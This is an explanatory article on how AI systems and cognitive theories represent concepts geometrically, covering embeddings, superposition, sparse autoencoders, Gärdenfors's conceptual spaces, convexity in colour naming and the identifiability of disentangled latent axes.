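# Spatial and geometric representations of concepts in AI, and whether they make systems easier to interpret

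## What does it mean to store a concept as a place or a shape?

A geometric representation of a concept encodes its meaning through position, distance, direction or containment in a mathematical space. For example, a system might store "banana" as a point or region near the one for "mango" and far from the one for "gravel". Engineers design some AI systems to work this way. Ordinary neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, also arrange concepts geometrically as they train, although nobody programs the arrangement. Both cases interest researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside a network, because people might be able to learn to read a space with meaningful distances and directions.

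### One banana, three encodings

A banana is very sweet, a little sour, hardly bitter and not salty. In this example, banana is the concept, and sweetness and sourness are two of its attributes. A relation connects the concept to something else, as in "a banana is sweeter than a lemon". The most familiar way to store this knowledge is in sentences, which anyone who reads English can understand from the words and their order.

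A language model computes on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Its software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the network then applies a sequence of operations that encode what each token means in its context. These operations run in layers, and the vector that one layer computes for one input is called an activation, or hidden state. For "banana", the activation might begin 0.31, −1.20, 0.07 and continue for thousands of entries. Sweetness is typically spread over many entries rather than stored in a single one, and each entry helps encode many other things. A vector like this is called distributed.

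Foods can be scored from 0 to 10 on four axes for sweet, sour, salty and bitter. A banana might be at (8, 2, 0, 1), a mango at (9, 3, 0, 0) and a lemon at (2, 9, 0, 2). By the ordinary distance formula, the banana is 1.7 units from the mango and 9.3 from the lemon, so foods that taste more alike are closer together. "Sweet" is a position along one axis, and "sweeter than" is a comparison of two numbers. Paul and Patricia Churchland (1999), in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, describe a similar account of real taste perception, in which the nervous system codes each taste as four firing rates, one for each type of receptor they count on the tongue. In the resulting space, similar tastes are close together, and a taste intermediate between two others lies between them.

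The taste example, (8, 2, 0, 1), and the activation are both vectors, and both can be described geometrically as points in a space. The activation's space has thousands of dimensions, and the activation lies nearer to some points in it than to others. The two examples differ in whether anyone knows what the distances, regions and axes mean.

Turning the axes of a space can make their labels wrong without changing the distances between points. If we keep only sweet and sour and turn the two axes by 45 degrees, the banana's (8, 2) becomes roughly (7.1, −4.2) and the lemon's (2, 9) becomes roughly (7.8, 4.9). The distance between them is still 9.2, but neither new number is a sweetness score, because each one mixes sweet with sour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 45-degree turn to illustrate how an artificial neuron, one of the units whose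 outputs make up an activation, can respond to several unrelated concepts even though the network keeps those concepts perfectly separate. The turn loses no information, so turning the axes back restores the original arrangement.

Two networks that learn the same task separately generally end up with axes that do not match. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of a Persian cat, which one network might encode as 512 numbers beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91 and another as 2,048 numbers beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. The lists have nothing in common entry by entry, but the angles between related concepts tend to agree across the two networks. Maiorca uses this agreement, along with examples that both networks have processed, to translate one network's activations into the other's without retraining either.

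### Designed encodings and emergent geometry

The taste axes are an example of a designed encoding, in which the builder decides in advance what distances, regions or axes mean. The best-known theory behind such designs is Peter Gärdenfors's, which treats concepts as regions in a space of meaningful dimensions. Emergent geometry, by contrast, is structure that a network develops during training, and someone has to work out what it means afterwards.

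In some spaces, distances have a clear meaning but individual coordinates do not. The psychologist Roger Shepard, whose work Piantadosi and colleagues take as a starting point, used a computer to place items in a space so that the distances between them matched people's judgements of similarity. Given only numerical ratings of how alike pairs of colours look, the method recovered the circular colour wheel. Shepard chose in advance what distance would mean, but the circle emerged from the ratings. A claim that a space "has meaning" therefore needs to specify which of its parts do.

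*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) distinguishes readable structure built into a model from structure that an analyst reconstructs from outside, and favours the first for auditing. But it concedes that forcing every part of a model to be readable harms the model's ability to represent knowledge, so it proposes readable checkpoints at a few places and leaves the rest of the network unconstrained.

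### Arrows, crowding and curves

Most descriptions of emergent geometry use four terms, which you can picture on a sheet of paper with a zero point marked in the middle.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network encodes each concept as a direction, and the distance along that direction represents the concept's strength. In an example from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), red is one direction and blue is another at right angles to it, so purple is the point (1, 1), the sum of the two. In a language model, the sums combine more directions. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) gives the example of "Paris", whose activation could be the sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, and would probably contain nothing related to baseball. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version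 of the hypothesis, in which networks encode all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they encode some features this way. One solid counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and the survey lists several. The weak version is much harder to refute, so Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. They want every claim about linear representation to be tied to a particular model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

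The sheet has room for only two arrows at right angles. Superposition packs more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between them. Five arrows can share the sheet if they point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Shi and colleagues work through a case with three arrows that shows how concepts can still be told apart. If the arrows are 120 degrees apart and only the first concept is present, at strength 1, measuring the point against each arrow gives 1 for the first and −½ for each of the others. A rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, a standard component of neural networks, then recovers the right answer exactly. But if all three concepts occur together at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the point lands on zero, where no method can distinguish it from an input with no concepts.

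Superposition therefore works when concepts are sparse, so that few occur at once. Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which popularized the idea, showed that very small networks can learn such arrangements. For example, a network could arrange six features in three dimensions as the corners of an octahedron. Spaces with more dimensions have room for far more concepts than a sheet of paper suggests, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains.

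A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network used to undo the packing. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its training penalises error in the rewritten activation and the use of too many directions at once. On the pentagon sheet, it would take a point and identify the one or two arrows that produced it. Researchers then inspect the inputs on which a given direction is active and try to label that direction.

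Some concepts, such as the days of the week, don't fit a single arrow. The days run in a cycle, but a straight line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends, while a circle keeps them next to each other. A smooth curve or surface like this, on which the activations for one concept lie, is called a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found weekdays arranged in a cycle inside the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. They treat the straight arrow as the simplest manifold, which makes the linear hypothesis a special case of their view. They acknowledge that the term "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. Separately, researchers disagree about how well SAEs capture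 curved shapes.

None of these terms belongs to a settled theory. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) state in *Xeno-Interpretability* that there is no accepted account of how language models organise meaning.

### Can a position be a meaning?

The idea that a place in a space could be a meaning, rather than just a label for one, is older than language models. Paul Churchland developed it from about 1986 by studying early neural networks. In the Blog of the APA's *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), Matthew Brown, a former doctoral student of Churchland's, summarises the view that learning gives a network a many-dimensional map of similarities and differences between the things it encounters, and that a concept is a dense region of that map. For example, a network that learns to sort faces into male and female will have a region for each, with ambiguous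 faces near the border and exaggerated ones at the extremes. Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, describe the same structure with a prototype at the centre of each region. On Churchland's account, thinking is transforming vectors into other vectors.

Brown holds that the account carries over to language models because they still consist of layers of units joined by weights, and that most of the changes since then, though technically large, matter little philosophically. This passes quickly over forty years of engineering, and Brown allows that the views may not survive closer scrutiny. Churchland also needs to explain when two networks share a concept, given that their axes differ. The natural reply is that they share it when their points stand in the same distance relations. Maiorca's translations between networks give this reply some support,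 but they show common structure only for related tasks and data, and common structure does not establish common meaning.

The classic objection, made by Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, concerns structure. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, a fact they call systematicity. They explain it by saying that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, have the same parts in different arrangements. They conclude that thought needs an inner code with sentence-like structure, a language of thought. A bare list of features lacks this structure. If a network stores the first thought as the features "John-as-lover", "loves" and "girl-as-beloved", then "John-as-lover" is no more closely related to "John-as-beloved" than to "has a handle", so nothing explains why a mind that can think one thought can think the other.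 The taste space has the same weakness. A point on its four axes can describe the taste of one food well, but it can't represent that one food is sweeter than another.

Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that a network could run a symbol system, as a computer chip runs a program. *Systematicity redux* summarizes the dilemma this creates for their opponents. A network theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and it is no alternative to a language of thought if it explains systematicity by implementing one.

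Piantadosi and colleagues reply that vectors can carry structured, symbol-like concepts if one considers the operations on the vectors as well as the vectors themselves. In their example from programming, a computer with no built-in fractions can store a/b as the pair (a, b) and add two fractions by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd). The rule, rather than the pair itself, makes a the numerator, and they argue that meaning in general comes from the role a vector plays in a larger computation. Other operations can bind a filler, such as John, to a role, so that a vector can represent John as the lover rather than the beloved. Relations can also appear as directions. Subtracting "car" from "cars" and adding the difference to "apple" gives a vector close to "apples".

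Piantadosi and colleagues present vectors as a way to unify earlier theories, including symbolic ones, so they seem willing to accept the half of the dilemma on which the network implements symbols. They show that vectors can represent structure, but their evidence that learned vectors do so is less consistent. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe word vectors solved 75% of analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. Piantadosi and colleagues also point out an unresolved tension in their proposal. Binding works best when the vectors for different symbols are random and unrelated, but related concepts must lie close together in a map of similarity.

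### Reading and auditing

Reading a representation means saying what it contains, while auditing also means checking that the reading is complete and that the system acts on that content. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model along which sweet foods score high and salty ones low. The researcher can now read sweetness from an activation, but this doesn't show whether the model uses that direction when it recommends a dessert, or whether the activation also contains information about the food that the researcher didn't look for.

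Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, which translate readily into the banana example.

| Level of claim | What a researcher would have to show about sweetness |
| --- | --- |
| Representation | Activations help to predict sweetness better than a guess made without them |
| Accessibility | A stated type of readout recovers the degree of sweetness to a set accuracy |
| Identification | The direction found is the one the network itself uses for sweetness |
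| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the original activation |
| Causal deployment | Changing the sweetness feature changes the model's answers by the route claimed |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts what happens in new situations that played no part in building it |

The first three levels concern reading, and the last three move towards auditing. The levels do not have to be reached in order. A reconstruction can preserve behaviour without reproducing the original computation, and even with a perfect account of sweetness, we would still not know what else the activation contains.

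Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers might locate a representation, switch it on and off, and measure its effects, yet have no human concept for what it represents. A more common danger is an explanation that sounds right but doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do. *Pando* (2026) therefore scores interpretability methods by how much they improve predictions of a model's behaviour over predictions made without looking inside it.

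A designed encoding is easy to read because the builder can look up which axis represents sweetness. But the label only records what the builder intended, so someone still has to check that the trained system put sweetness and nothing else on that axis, and that later stages of the system use it. When the geometry emerges during training, the first hard task is working out what it represents. Checking either kind requires a standard, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that existing tests of whether an explanation reflects a model's behaviour can give opposite results for the same explanation. An auditor has to decide which comparisons matter for the case before running any.

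## How can a region of a space stand for a concept?

One banana is a point in the taste space. But the word "banana" covers green bananas and overripe ones, and "sweet" covers honey as well as mangoes, so a single point cannot stand for either word. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that a concept is a region of the space, and that an object falls under the concept if its point lies inside the region. He calls such a space a conceptual space. *Conceptual spaces as a framework for knowledge representation* (Gärdenfors, 2004) offers it partly to supply the higher-level theory of representation that work on neural networks largely lacked.

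### From axes to concepts

The theory starts from quality dimensions, which are the respects in which two things can be alike or different, such as temperature, weight, pitch or hue. Dimensions are integral if something can't have a value on one without having a value on the others. For example, a tone with a pitch must also have a loudness, as Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors (2024) note in *Conceptual Coherence*. An apple's weight and colour are separable, because we can specify one and leave the other open. A domain is a set of integral dimensions that are separable from all others, such as the colour domain, which consists of hue, saturation and brightness.

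An object is a point, with a value on every dimension. A property, such as red or sweet, is a region within a single domain. Gärdenfors adds that a natural property, the kind that languages have simple words for, occupies a convex region. This means that anything between two members is also a member. If fruits with sweetness 6 and 9 both count as sweet, a fruit with sweetness 7.5 must count too. An invented word for "very sweet or not sweet at all" fails this condition because its region has a gap in the middle.

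A full concept, such as apple, consists of a convex region in each of several relevant domains, along with salience weights for how much each domain matters. The definition in *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2017) also includes correlations between domains, such as a tendency for redder apples to be sweeter.

### Distance and similarity

Within a domain, Gärdenfors measures distance with the ordinary Euclidean formula, plus a weight w for each dimension:

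d(x, y) = √( w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + … )

The total distance between two objects is the sum of their distances in each domain, each multiplied by that domain's weight. Mathematicians call this Manhattan distance, because someone walking through a grid of streets must cover the east–west and north–south stretches separately. If two fruits are 3 units apart in taste and 4 units apart in colour, and all weights are 1, their total distance is 7. If the same two differences lay along two dimensions of one domain, the distance would be √(9 + 16) = 5.

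Bechberger and Kühnberger cite psychological evidence for this division. For example, when stimuli differ in both size and brightness, Manhattan distance matches people's similarity ratings better than Euclidean distance does. This evidence is weaker than it looks because psychologists also use whether Euclidean distance fits better as one test of whether dimensions are integral, as Gärdenfors (2019) acknowledges in *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*. To some extent, then, the metric defines the domains.

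The similarity of two items is e^(−c·d), where d is the distance between them and the constant c sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. Identical items have a similarity of 1. If c is 0.2, the banana and the mango from the earlier example, which are 1.7 units apart, have a similarity of 0.71, while the banana and the lemon, which are 9.3 units apart, have a similarity of 0.16. Gärdenfors took the formula from Roger Shepard, according to Scholz's dissertation *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (2025).

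### Why prototypes produce convex regions

Gärdenfors has an explanation for why regions might be convex. Suppose that a mind or a machine stores one typical example of each category, a prototype, and assigns every new item to the nearest one. A point x is nearer to prototype p than to prototype q when

w₁(x₁ − p₁)² + w₂(x₂ − p₂)² < w₁(x₁ − q₁)² + w₂(x₂ − q₂)²

If we multiply out the squares, w₁x₁² and w₂x₂² appear on both sides and cancel. No squared x remains, so the boundary between the two categories is a straight line, or a flat plane in three dimensions. The points on p's side of the boundary form a half-space, which is convex. With more prototypes, p's region is the overlap of several half-spaces, one for each other prototype. An overlap of convex sets is convex, because a line segment inside every set is also inside their overlap. The resulting map of regions is a Voronoi diagram.

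For example, let the prototype lemon be at sweetness 2 and sourness 9, and the prototype orange at (6, 5). With equal weights, the boundary is the line on which sourness exceeds sweetness by exactly 3. A new fruit at (3, 6) falls on this line, so the rule cannot classify it. Changing the weights breaks the tie:

| Weights | Squared distance to lemon | Squared distance to orange | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
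| Equal | 1 + 9 = 10 | 9 + 1 = 10 | Undecided |
| Sweetness doubled | 2 + 9 = 11 | 18 + 1 = 19 | Lemon |
| Sourness doubled | 1 + 18 = 19 | 9 + 2 = 11 | Orange |

The fruit stays at (3, 6) while the boundary pivots around (4, 7), the midpoint between the two prototypes. Bechberger and Kühnberger let the weights depend on context. For example, a cook deciding how much sugar to add cares mostly about sweetness and would treat the fruit like a lemon, while a diner who can't tolerate acid cares mostly about sourness and would treat it like an orange. So even in a space with clear axes, an object's coordinates alone don't determine how a system will classify it. A person interpreting the space also needs to know the prototypes and the weights being used.

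Jäger's *Convex Meanings and Evolutionary Stability* derives convex meanings without assuming any prototypes at the start. It uses evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviour spreads when success leads to imitation or reproduction. In these games, a speaker has fewer words than things to describe, and both players do better the closer the hearer's guess is to what the speaker saw. The speaker's best choice is therefore the word whose usual interpretation is nearest to what they saw. Over many rounds, the players can settle on meanings that form a Voronoi diagram.

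Gärdenfors treats convexity as a prediction to test, and nearest-prototype sorting as one possible explanation if the prediction holds. He doesn't rely on that explanation alone, because length and weight have no prototypes, yet "long" and "heavy" still pick out convex regions. The nearest-prototype rule can also conflict with convexity, since it can produce regions that are not convex when the metric isn't Euclidean.

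### Colour words in 110 languages

Colour is the easiest place to test the prediction, because researchers already have a well-established colour space and a large body of data on colour words. The space, CIELAB, has one axis from black to white, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow, and its distances approximate how different two colours look. The World Color Survey, which Kay and Cook describe in *World Color Survey*, recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name colours, averaging 24 speakers per language. Each speaker saw 330 colour chips one at a time in random order and gave each a basic colour term. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus black, white and the greys between them.

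Jäger (2010) used these data in *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets* and found support for convex colour categories in all the languages. A talk from the same year, *The semantics of color terms* (Jäger, 2010), describes the method. Individual speakers' answers were extremely noisy, so Jäger extracted the main patterns across the whole survey and used them to smooth each speaker's map of colour categories. The smoothing used only the naming answers, not the chips' positions in CIELAB, so it could not directly build convexity into the result. Jäger then fitted the flat boundary that best separated each pair of categories on a map. Together these boundaries enclose convex regions, which on average put 93.7% of the chips in the correct category. This figure measures agreement with the smoothed maps, not with the speakers' original answers.

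In the most recent test, *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) confirm that colour categories are close to convex but question how much this explains. They used the same survey but a different measure. For each category, they found the smallest convex region containing all its chips and calculated what share of that region the category fills, so a perfectly convex category scores 1. The real naming systems scored high, but so did artificial systems made by shifting each language's categories around the hue circle by each of 39 possible amounts. Only 13% of the real systems were more convex than all of their own shifted versions.

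Efficiency separated real from artificial colour-naming systems much better than convexity did. A naming system is efficient if it conveys as much as possible about the intended colour for a given level of complexity. Among the real systems, 93% were more efficient than all of their shifted versions. Adding convexity to a statistical model that already used efficiency barely helped it pick out the real system.

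Convexity and efficiency also don't always occur together. Imel and Zaslavsky generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems, many of them highly inefficient. Because they searched specifically for inefficient systems, the count shows that such systems exist, but not how common they are among all convex ones. They also proved that an optimally efficient system can be non-convex. Suppose a friend needs to know only whether to walk straight (forwards or backwards) or to turn (left or right). The words "straight" and "turn" are enough, but neither category is convex, because each covers two opposite directions and leaves out those in between.

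Lindsay Skinner's thesis on colour naming gives convexity a larger role, concluding that it is an essential feature of efficient systems. Imel and Zaslavsky also find that the most efficient colour systems are mostly convex, but they and Skinner differ over whether convexity contributes anything itself or merely accompanies efficiency. It might, for example, make colour systems easier to learn. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) uses neural networks as stand-ins for human learners and reports that they learn more accurately when the colour systems are more convex, though it cautions that nobody has established whether such networks share the learning biases of animals. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) argues that convexity may be necessary for human-like categories but is not sufficient, and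 notes that proponents of convexity accept this.

There is less evidence for convexity outside colour. Imel and Zaslavsky cite an experiment with drawings of containers, in which the objects people judged typical of each category formed mostly convex regions. They also list cases that seem to conflict with the theory. In Northern Paiute, a Native American language, grandparents and grandchildren use reciprocal terms for each other, and it is hard to place the two on a family tree without putting the parents between them. Some languages have one word for fish and another for all other animals, which would put land mammals and sea mammals in the same category but on opposite sides of fish.

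### Swans, and very tall toddlers

Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that every argument for convexity rests on controversial assumptions, and offers swans as a counterexample. Swans are black or white, but not any shade in between, so their region in the colour domain has a gap. Gärdenfors replies that whether something is a swan depends mostly on its shape, not its colour, and that explorers who found a yellow bird otherwise like a swan would call it a swan.

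The reply is plausible for swans, but if a theorist can drop any domain in which a concept turns out to have a gap, no gap can count as evidence against the theory. The theory needs a rule for deciding which domains belong to a concept, and that rule must be set before anyone looks at the data. Shape raises a related difficulty. Gärdenfors predicts that the possible shapes of an apple form a convex region in a space of shapes, but admits that nobody can test this directly until someone specifies the structure of that space.

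Bechberger and Kühnberger raise a more technical objection about correlations between domains. A point lies between two others if passing through it doesn't lengthen the trip from one to the other. With Euclidean distance, only points on the straight line between the two qualify. With Manhattan distance, many routes are equally short, so every point in the rectangle with the two at opposite corners qualifies. A convex region that spans several one-dimensional domains must therefore be a box with sides parallel to the axes.

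The concept "child" in the domains of age and height illustrates the problem. A two-year-old who is 85 cm tall is a child, and so is a twelve-year-old who is 150 cm tall. The rectangle between them includes a two-year-old who is 150 cm tall, so a convex concept of "child" has to include that case as fully as the other two. The region can't express that children get taller as they get older.

Bechberger and Kühnberger solve this by requiring regions to be star-shaped, a weaker condition than convexity. A region is star-shaped if it has a centre such that every point between the centre and any member is also a member. We can build one from overlapping boxes. One box might cover ages 0 to 7 and heights from 50 to 120 cm, and another ages 5 to 14 and heights from 100 to 165 cm. The combined region includes both ordinary children but not the giant toddler, and the overlap, around age 6 and 110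 cm, is the prototype. Bechberger and Kühnberger also make the edges fuzzy. Points in the boxes have a membership of 1, and membership outside them falls with distance according to the similarity formula above.

When two concepts are combined, the overlap of their star-shaped regions is not always star-shaped. The method repairs this by stretching the boxes until they meet at a common point, but the repaired region can then contain points that did not belong to both original concepts. The star-shaped region for "child" also seems to describe what children are usually like rather than what makes someone a child, since a two-year-old who was 150 cm tall would still be a child.

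The objection also depends on using Manhattan distance to decide what lies between two points. *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (Tull, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) defines convexity by mixing points in proportion, as on a straight line, even across domains. Under that definition, a slanted ellipse running from small, young children to tall, older ones is convex, and so can express the correlation. The paper's general definition of a graded concept allows a bell-shaped curve with the same slant. Bechberger and Kühnberger considered a similar option, Euclidean distance across domains, but rejected it because it fits people's similarity ratings less well and because domains would then have much less effect on distance. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors allow the metric to vary with the context. They also focus on correlations in their recent work, proposing that a concept such as "bird"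 seems coherent to people because its features vary together, as beak shape does with feeding habits.

### Can justice be a region?

The dimensions of justice are much less obvious than those of fruits and colours. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors concede in a footnote that abstract concepts, such as freedom, dignity and inflation, "cannot be easily analyzed in terms of dimensions", and they limit their account to concepts of objects.

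A space for justice might have axes for how equally an arrangement shares out benefits, how far people get what they deserve, and how impartial its procedures are. Each tax system or court ruling would then be a point. The space would represent one kind of disagreement, in which two people accept the same facts about a tax system but weight equality and desert differently, just as the cook and the diner classified the same fruit differently. But desert and impartiality are themselves abstract concepts that need analysis, whereas sweetness can be tied to receptors on the tongue. People who disagree about justice may also disagree about which axes belong in the space, and reweighting can't represent that unless the space already includes every axis that anyone proposes.

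In defence of the theory, Gärdenfors says that success with colour never guaranteed success elsewhere, and that convexity in non-perceptual domains is a hypothesis to test. Scholz points out that philosophers have already used conceptual spaces to represent identity and knowledge, and to analyse currents of French feminism. Scholz also describes work by Warglien and Gärdenfors in which meaning arises from a "meeting of minds", as people whose spaces differ adjust to each other until they understand one another well enough to cooperate. On this view, a community would negotiate a shared concept of justice, without needing a sense organ to supply it. As further evidence, Imel and Zaslavsky mention a proposed universal for words about possibility and necessity, such as "may" and "must", that is equivalent to convexity.

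These replies show that researchers can draw spaces for abstract concepts, but not that the spaces explain anything. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* points out that a universal is only as informative as the space of possible meanings behind it. For colour, that space comes from many perceptual experiments done independently of the claim about convexity. Nothing comparable exists for justice, and someone who chooses the axes after seeing the examples can make almost any concept convex. For example, justice would be convex on a single axis from "unjust" to "just", but that axis wouldn't explain what justice is.

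## What gives the axes of a concept space their meaning?

The most direct way to know what an axis means is to choose it, as with the taste axes, and ask people to score every item on it. But collecting the ratings takes a lot of work. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) draws on a study in which people rated 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, which requires 10,514 scores even with one rater per noun. Chatterjee, Gajbhiye and Schockaert, in *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?*, say that reliance on human judgements has kept conceptual spaces to narrow domains such as colour and taste. It can also be hard to know which dimensions to ask about, as with justice. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026), a study of chess strategies, notes this difficulty for abstract concepts in general.

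### Axes from similarity judgements

People can often judge how alike two things look without knowing which dimensions they are comparing. Multidimensional scaling, the method behind Shepard's colour circle, uses these judgements to build a space with a chosen number of dimensions. *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (Sanders, Dickson and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to 360 photographs of rocks, using a version that needs only the rank order of the judgements.

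The 360 photographs form 360 × 359 / 2 = 64,620 pairs, and doubling the number of photographs would roughly quadruple the number of pairs. In the human data that Sanders and colleagues took from earlier work, most pairs had only one or two ratings.

The resulting map has no labelled axes. The similarity judgements determine the distances between rocks, but rotating the map leaves those distances unchanged, so the judgements can't determine which way the axes should point. To name the axes, Sanders and colleagues used people's ratings of the rocks on seven dimensions, including lightness, grain size and shininess. They rotated and stretched each map until its axes matched the rated dimensions as closely as possible. The human map has an eighth axis, which seems to involve shape, but nobody had collected ratings for it.

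Sanders and colleagues also collected judgements with less effort by having vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, rate each pair's similarity from 1 to 9. After alignment, the map from OpenAI's GPT-4o correlated with the human one at 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red–green hue. When the map had ten dimensions instead of eight, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. The model's judgements contained the colour information, but it was spread over more than eight dimensions. The GPT-4o map was also better than the human map at predicting how people sorted rocks into categories, perhaps because the human judgements were so sparse. *Cheaper Spaces* (Moullec and Douven, 2025) reduces the effort further by taking distances from ready-made spaces of word meanings. Both methods still need the ratings that name the axes.

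### Why unlabelled data can't fix the axes

In the 2010s, researchers tried to get networks to find the right axes from raw data, without any raters. They wanted disentangled representations, in which each underlying factor of the data has its own axis. The usual tool was the variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, called latent variables, and the decoder reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes the latent variables towards a fixed distribution, usually a round Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction.

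The roundness of the cloud makes its axes arbitrary. Suppose that two hidden factors, ripeness z₁ and size z₂, generate pictures of bananas, and that a decoder f turns them into a picture f(z₁, z₂). If both factors are measured from their averages in suitable units, the density of the cloud is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the centre. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new variables:

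u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Multiplying out the squares shows that u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so the new variables form exactly the same round cloud. A second decoder, g, can undo the turn before doing what f does:

g(u₁, u₂) = f((u₁ − u₂)/√2, (u₁ + u₂)/√2)

The two models produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. In the first, one axis is ripeness and the other is size. In the second, the axes are rotated, so one runs from small, unripe bananas to large, ripe ones, and the other from small, ripe bananas to large, unripe ones. No number of unlabelled pictures can show which model is right, and the same is true for any other angle of rotation. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this rotation to explain why ordinary VAEs don't guarantee what their latent variables mean.

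Locatello, Bauer and colleagues had already proved a more general result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). For any smooth distribution of two or more independent factors, there are infinitely many ways to mix the factors so that each new variable depends on all the old ones, yet the data look the same. This is true even of a square cloud, which a rotation alone would visibly change. One can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the stretching.

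Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models did separate the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels. Such successes are consistent with the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee for arbitrary data. Particular data might still have structure that favours the right axes.

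### Assumptions that stop the rotation

Khemakhem and colleagues avoid this problem by observing an extra variable with the data, such as a class label or the time. Suppose each banana picture has a date. In some weeks the bananas vary a lot in ripeness but little in size, so the cloud for those weeks is longer along the ripeness axis and would look different if rotated. If the factors are independent within each week, and their distributions change enough from week to week, only the original axes fit every week. Roughly speaking, a change in the averages alone is not enough, because it can leave the factors mixed together.

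Another solution is to restrict how the factors affect the data. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) requires each factor to change the picture in a direction perpendicular to the changes made by the other factors. This alone doesn't rule out rotating a round Gaussian, so the paper also requires either that the factors are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, or that every combination of their values is possible.

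Simon and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a ball on a field. The ball's position can be described by left–right and up–down coordinates, or by its distance and direction from the centre. On a rectangular field, every left–right position can occur with every up–down position, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners. The condition therefore selects left–right and up–down as the axes. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, it would select distance and direction instead.

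Simon and colleagues present their proof as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which applies when no such assumptions are made. Whether real concepts satisfy these assumptions is still an open question. Simon and colleagues treat the perpendicular effects as part of the definition of a meaningful concept, not as a finding. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) similarly identifies factors by how they act on the data instead of how often their values occur.

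Even when the assumptions hold, these methods don't label the axes. The proof by Simon and colleagues recovers the factors in an unknown order and on scales that may be stretched. If a network learned an axis that tracks only ripeness, someone would still have to vary the value on that axis and look at the resulting pictures to find out what it tracks.

### Training with labels

Labels can both orient the axes and name them. In *The Conceptual VAE*, Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022) trained a VAE on drawings that each show a single shape, with labels from four of Gärdenfors's domains: colour, size, shape and position. Each domain has its own axis. Each concept, such as red, is a bell curve on its domain's axis, and the network learns the curve's centre and width. The concept is therefore a region with soft edges.

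Suppose a training image has the labels green, medium, triangle and bottom. The encoder places the image on all four axes. Training penalises any mismatch between its place on the colour axis and the curve for green, between its place on the size axis and the curve for medium, and so on. A second penalty, for errors in reconstructing the image, keeps the placement informative about its appearance. Rotating the axes would move images away from the curves for their labels, so the first penalty would now rise.

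After training on 3,000 images, the centres on the colour axis were −0.77 for blue, −0.08 for green and 0.83 for red. The system classifies a new image by finding the best-matching curve on each axis. On 300 test images, it classified colour and shape correctly every time, size 99% of the time and position 97% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues point out that this task would be trivial for an ordinary image classifier. They used it to check that the axes carried the intended information.

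The labels contained no information about order, yet "medium" ended up between "small" and "large". When the images included all the colours of the rainbow, the order along the axis was blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green. This is the colour wheel cut open between green and blue, though in other training runs the cut fell elsewhere. Blue and green are therefore at opposite ends of this axis, even though they are neighbours on the wheel. Someone who knew only that the axis was called "colour" would not expect this.

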